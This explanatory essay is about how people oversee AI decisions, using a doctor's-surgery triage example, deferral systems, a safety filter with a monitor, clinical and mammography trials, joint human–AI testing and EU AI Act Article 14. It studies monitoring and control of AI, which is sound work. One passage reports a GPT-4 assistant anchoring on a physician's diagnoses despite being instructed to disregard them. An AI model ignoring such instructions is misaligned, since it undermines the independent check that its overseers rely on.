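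The AI's uncertainty isn't a sufficient reason to pass a case to a person. If a message is so garbled that the receptionist can't understand it either, sending it to her only uses up her time, and asking the patient would be better.

In practice, nobody knows either party's chance of error on a new message. The routing rules that Shi and colleagues tested on questions about AI behaviour failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. *CAREFUL JUDGE* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral system called CARE that is meant to overcome this by learning from every answer a person gives. The paper calls a decision "human-aligned" if it matches the one the human reviewer would make, which is a form of output alignment with the reviewer as the standard.

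CARE handles a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. An AI model gives an answer and states how confident it is.
2. CARE corrects both, using earlier cases on which people disagreed with the model. The corrections carry over to similar cases. If a driving system misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, for example, CARE would also adjust its confidence at junctions like it.
3. If the corrected confidence is above a threshold, CARE accepts the answer. Otherwise a person decides.
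4. CARE also sends people some cases that it could have accepted, because their answers will help it learn.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal calibration. In simplified form, suppose the surgery will tolerate errors on 5% of messages and has 1,000 past messages with known answers. CARE finds a confidence level that the AI exceeded on only 25 of its mistakes, or 2.5% of all the messages. If that level is 93%, CARE accepts the AI's answers with confidence above 93% and sends the rest to the receptionist. The target is half of the 5% because CARE uses the same human answers to correct the AI and to set the threshold, and the proof requires a margin for this reuse. CARE also has to weight the past cases, because people mostly saw the difficult ones.

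Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a final decision differing from the reviewer's stays within the chosen limit throughout the system's use. This holds however inaccurate the AI is, because more questions go to people when the AI is less accurate.

The researchers tested CARE on driving collisions, hate speech, robots' use of tools, and workplace hazards. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, while a method that set a threshold without correcting the AI sent 57.1%. CARE also worked better with overconfident models. When the researchers switched to the AI's own stated confidence, which was too high, the simpler method sent people an extra 28% of cases, but CARE sent about as many as before.

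No people took part in these tests. The researchers used the datasets' own labels as the human answers, and the guarantee assumes that the person is always right. If a fifth of the messages reach a real receptionist and she gets 10% of those wrong, she adds two percentage points of error that the guarantee doesn't count, and CARE learns from her mistakes too. The proof also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, an assumption that would fail if a new disease reached the town.

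A limit on average error can also fail to protect the most serious cases. If only 4% of messages were urgent, a system that marked every message as routine would be wrong 4% of the time and meet a 5% limit while missing every heart attack. In the driving test, CARE's average error stayed below the limit in each of six kinds of traffic situation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A surgery would need a separate, stricter limit for urgent messages, and enough urgent messages to calibrate it.

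### Changing how people decide

Most organisations still want a person to see each case, so researchers have tried to make people think harder about the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) popularised "cognitive forcing" for this purpose. In the study, 199 people replaced ingredients to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

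That result made it a popular remedy to have people commit to a view before seeing the AI's, though this did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI. A randomised trial of diagnosis had more encouraging results for redesigned workflows, but it also showed a new problem with committing first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model analysed each case, compared its reasoning with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and invited discussion. Its outputs appeared to be aligned, and they were accurate on most of the cases.

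| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of three points. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. Part of the gain from 75% to 82% may have come from a second look at the case, since both scores came from the same physicians.

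The AI's answers were less independent when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, compared with 3% if it had not. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A physician who answers first to avoid anchoring on the AI may therefore cause the AI to anchor on the physician's answer. Withholding that answer until the AI has given its own might prevent this, but Everett and colleagues didn't test it.

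An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of the chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement, since the AI alone was about as accurate in both trials. That is plausible, but the physicians in the second trial also had more experience with chatbots. Under this workflow, when physicians consulted the AI second, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

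In their later trial of 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested a lighter remedy, a nudge. A nudge changes how the screen presents a choice but leaves people free to choose as before.

A nudge has to be selective to be useful. Suppose the surgery's AI is right 90% of the time, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes causes the receptionist to correct 20 percentage points more of its wrong answers but keep three points fewer of its right ones. Joint accuracy changes by

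0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 percentage points.

The warning makes her a much better critic of the AI but makes her decisions slightly worse. A coloured label shown only beside doubtful answers could do better, because it wouldn't reduce her trust in the other answers. But it would need a signal that distinguishes the AI's mistakes from its right answers. If confident answers were also labelled green, a green label on a mistake could make her check it even less carefully.

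### Blocking outputs that leave no way back

Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter constrains the AI instead of the person. It consists of a fallback policy designed only to avoid disaster, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed output, and a rule for replacing outputs that fail the check.

Let *m* again be the AI's internal state, and let *u* be the output it proposes. The monitor estimates Δ(*m*, *u*), the smallest safety margin that would ever occur if the AI gave output *u*, then followed the fallback policy from that point on, while the person responded as badly as the designers allow. The simplest rule is:

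- If Δ(*m*, *u*) is positive, give *u*.
- Otherwise, give the fallback's output.

Suppose that at nine in the morning, the surgery's AI proposes to mark the message "tight chest since the gym" as routine. A nurse checks the routine pile at noon, and the fallback can add a warning to the message before then, so the filter allows the mark. If the AI proposes the same mark at 5:55 p.m., just before the surgery closes, nobody will look at the message until tomorrow. The fallback can no longer correct the mark in time, so the filter replaces it with "call now". Overriding the AI at nine as well would have been just as safe, but it would have led to an unnecessary urgent call whenever the pain turned out to be a pulled muscle.

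Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the starting state is safe, the monitor predicts correctly, and the person stays within the allowed responses, then the AI never enters a state where, by its own assessment, a failure may have happened. The theorem holds for any underlying AI, even one with badly aligned outputs, and for any fallback, though a poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often. For instance, the filter must block doubtful marks much earlier if the surgery's only fallback is to call an ambulance than if a nurse is on duty.

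The filter removes the need for a well-aligned AI but requires an accurate monitor. A monitor for a car can use the laws of motion, but one for a conversation has to predict what people might do after reading a sentence, either by learning which situations are dangerous or by simulating a user who keeps making the worst allowed choice. Bajcsy and Fisac noted that existing filters were all for physical systems such as robots. They expect filters for generative AI to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would remain possible. A filter also can't protect a patient from a danger that the AI has no way to perceive.

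### How breast screening in Sweden used AI

The best evidence that careful design can work comes from a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram, because one often misses cancers that another would see. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial used an AI program called Transpara to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. The program was aligned only in the sense that its risk scores were accurate.

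The researchers randomly assigned each woman's scan to the usual two readers or to the new process, which worked as follows:

1. The AI gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each score.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists knew the score but first read the scan without the AI's marks. If the score was 8 or above, they then looked again with marks on any suspicious areas.
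4. The AI flagged the riskiest 1% of scans. The radiologists' instructions were to call these women back for more tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

Several details of the process protected against failures discussed earlier. A person read every scan, so no cancer could be missed because nobody had looked at the scan. The AI marked suspicious areas on only about 30% of scans, to limit distraction and false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. If the AI couldn't process a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

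The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates in the first row are from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
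| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI process found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new process if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers, and they could.

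The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to women. The AI process found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, as screening is meant to do. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial's analyses did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It is somewhat encouraging that the improvement held for invasive cancers, and that the cancers diagnosed between screenings were less often large or invasive in the AI group.

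Springer Medicine reports that in the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the radiologists called back only 38.6% of those the AI rated in the riskiest 1%, despite their instructions. Of the 189 women they called back from this group, 136 had cancer, and they accounted for more than half of the cancers found with AI. The AI's flag therefore directed the radiologists to the right group, but they still had to rule out many false alarms.

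The trial compared two complete processes, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores, the marks or the instruction about the top 1%. It also involved only one reading centre and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. But AI has done well in routine screening elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women when they used AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the screening programme started using AI, while false alarms fell. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gains.

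A better AI won't necessarily find more of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of Transpara used in the trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at screening. Still, a hospital that judged the new version by its agreement with radiologists would probably overestimate its benefit to patients.

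### The case for AI alone

The Swedish process kept a radiologist involved in every scan, but Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that people will soon make some medical decisions worse. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical tasks by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work will probably introduce more errors than they correct.

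Two authors have a financial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online health-care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check how far the evidence supports the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

Much of the evidence is strong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI pairs do worse than AI alone when the AI is better than the human. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, physicians with AI showed no advantage over AI alone. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

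Other comparisons are less fair to the physicians. In one test of 56 difficult cases, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests.

AI can already work alone on some narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. Among 900 participants, the program detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets set in advance for approval by the US regulator.

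In breast screening, however, adding a radiologist to the AI did not clearly reduce the number of cancers found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study that compared several ways of reading the same scans. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't proof that the radiologist helped. The diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference between AI alone and physicians with AI, although it scored only 30 of the AI's answers.

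Even where AI alone is more accurate, people may be needed to recover from its failures. In the Swedish trial, a scan that the AI couldn't process went to radiologists who read mammograms every day. A hospital that had dismissed its radiologists would have nobody to read that scan, or to take over during an outage or after an update that made the AI worse. However, people can be available to take over without approving each decision. A hospital could let the AI work alone while its radiologists read a random sample of scans, which would keep them in practice and reveal whether the AI was getting worse.

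Rare cases are another reason to keep a person involved. Suppose the surgery's AI alone gets 10 messages in 1,000 wrong, four of them from people having heart attacks. With the receptionist, the errors rise to 20, but only one involves a heart attack. The AI alone makes 13 fewer minor errors but three more serious ones, so the surgery should keep her if a missed heart attack is more than about four times as bad as a minor error. Nearly everyone would agree that it is, but the case for keeping her depends on her catching those heart attacks.

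Accountability is harder to measure. A patient harmed by a wrong decision should be able to ask someone why it happened and get it corrected. The receptionist can explain and correct a decision only if she understands it and has the power to change it. If she has ten seconds per message and no way to spot mistakes, her approval gives the surgery someone to blame without making the patient safer. It would be more honest for the surgery to take responsibility for the AI's decisions and give patients an easy way to reach a doctor who can overrule the AI.

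I think Emanuel and colleagues are right that a human check needs evidence just as the AI does. For a narrow task with clear outcomes, patients can be safer without a person approving each case if tests show that the person adds more errors, and more serious ones, than they remove. The average scores that Emanuel and colleagues mostly cite aren't enough to justify dropping that approval for triage at a doctor's surgery, where messages vary widely and the rare mistakes are the worst ones.

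### Testing people and AI together

Joint Activity Testing, the method behind the experiment with nurses and the red bar, has four main steps:

1. Choose realistic cases with known outcomes, including some that are difficult for the AI.
2. Sort them by how good the AI's output is on each one.
3. Have the people who would use the AI assess the cases with and without it.
4. Compare their results separately at each level of AI performance, without averaging across levels.

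Suppose the surgery tests an AI and finds the following:

| AI's output | Share of messages | Change in the receptionist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | +10 points |
| Middling | 8% | 0 |
| Misleading | 2% | −60 points |

Her accuracy rises by 7.8 points on average, but when the AI's output is misleading, she gets more than half of the messages she would have got right without it wrong. If those messages are mostly about heart attacks with unusual symptoms, the AI could make the surgery more dangerous for patients. A test with 50 randomly chosen messages would have a 36% chance of including no misleading outputs, so the surgery might never discover the problem. Joint Activity Testing deliberately includes misleading outputs.

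In AI Frontiers, the method's developers add that choosing experienced staff doesn't remove the need for testing, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. They also warn against fixing each failure that a test reveals and then declaring the system safe, since no test covers every situation and a fix can introduce new weaknesses. They prefer to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. For the surgery, this might mean a screen that shows what the AI has not read, so that the receptionist knows to open an attached photograph.

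The method's developers report that every AI tool they have tested this way looked impressive alone but had significant weaknesses when people used it. They say that testing people and AI together is the only reliable way to predict the effects of such tools. They have an obvious interest in their own method, but the evidence from nurses and physicians supports their main point. They acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of AI and takes expertise to design, and they are working on software and a guide to make it easier.

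Like the experiments with planted errors, a joint test doesn't show how often each kind of output occurs in ordinary use. The Swedish trial measured results with errors occurring at their real rate, but it needed about 106,000 women and years of follow-up. A small joint test can sensibly come first, to find dangerous designs before anyone relies on them, followed by a trial or careful monitoring to measure what happens in ordinary use. Because skills and habits change, the surgery should also repeat the joint test after its staff have used the AI for a while.

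### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must enable the people in charge to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

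A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A receptionist who needs her manager's permission to override the AI would arguably lack that authority.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which the National Law Review says include medical devices and machinery. If a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, developers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements,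 as long as they don't significantly change its design.

The developers of Joint Activity Testing criticise Article 14 for demanding human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. The criticism is partly fair. Article 14 recognises automation bias, but its remedy is to make overseers aware of it, and awareness didn't stop wrong advice from misleading the trained physicians in Pakistan. A system could have an override button, a clear display and a warning about overreliance, and its users might still correct hardly any of its mistakes.

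But Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". Regulators could interpret that word strictly and ask a developer to show how often typical users notice the system's most dangerous kinds of error and correct them in time. A developer could answer with results from a joint test, but not with measurements of the AI's accuracy alone.
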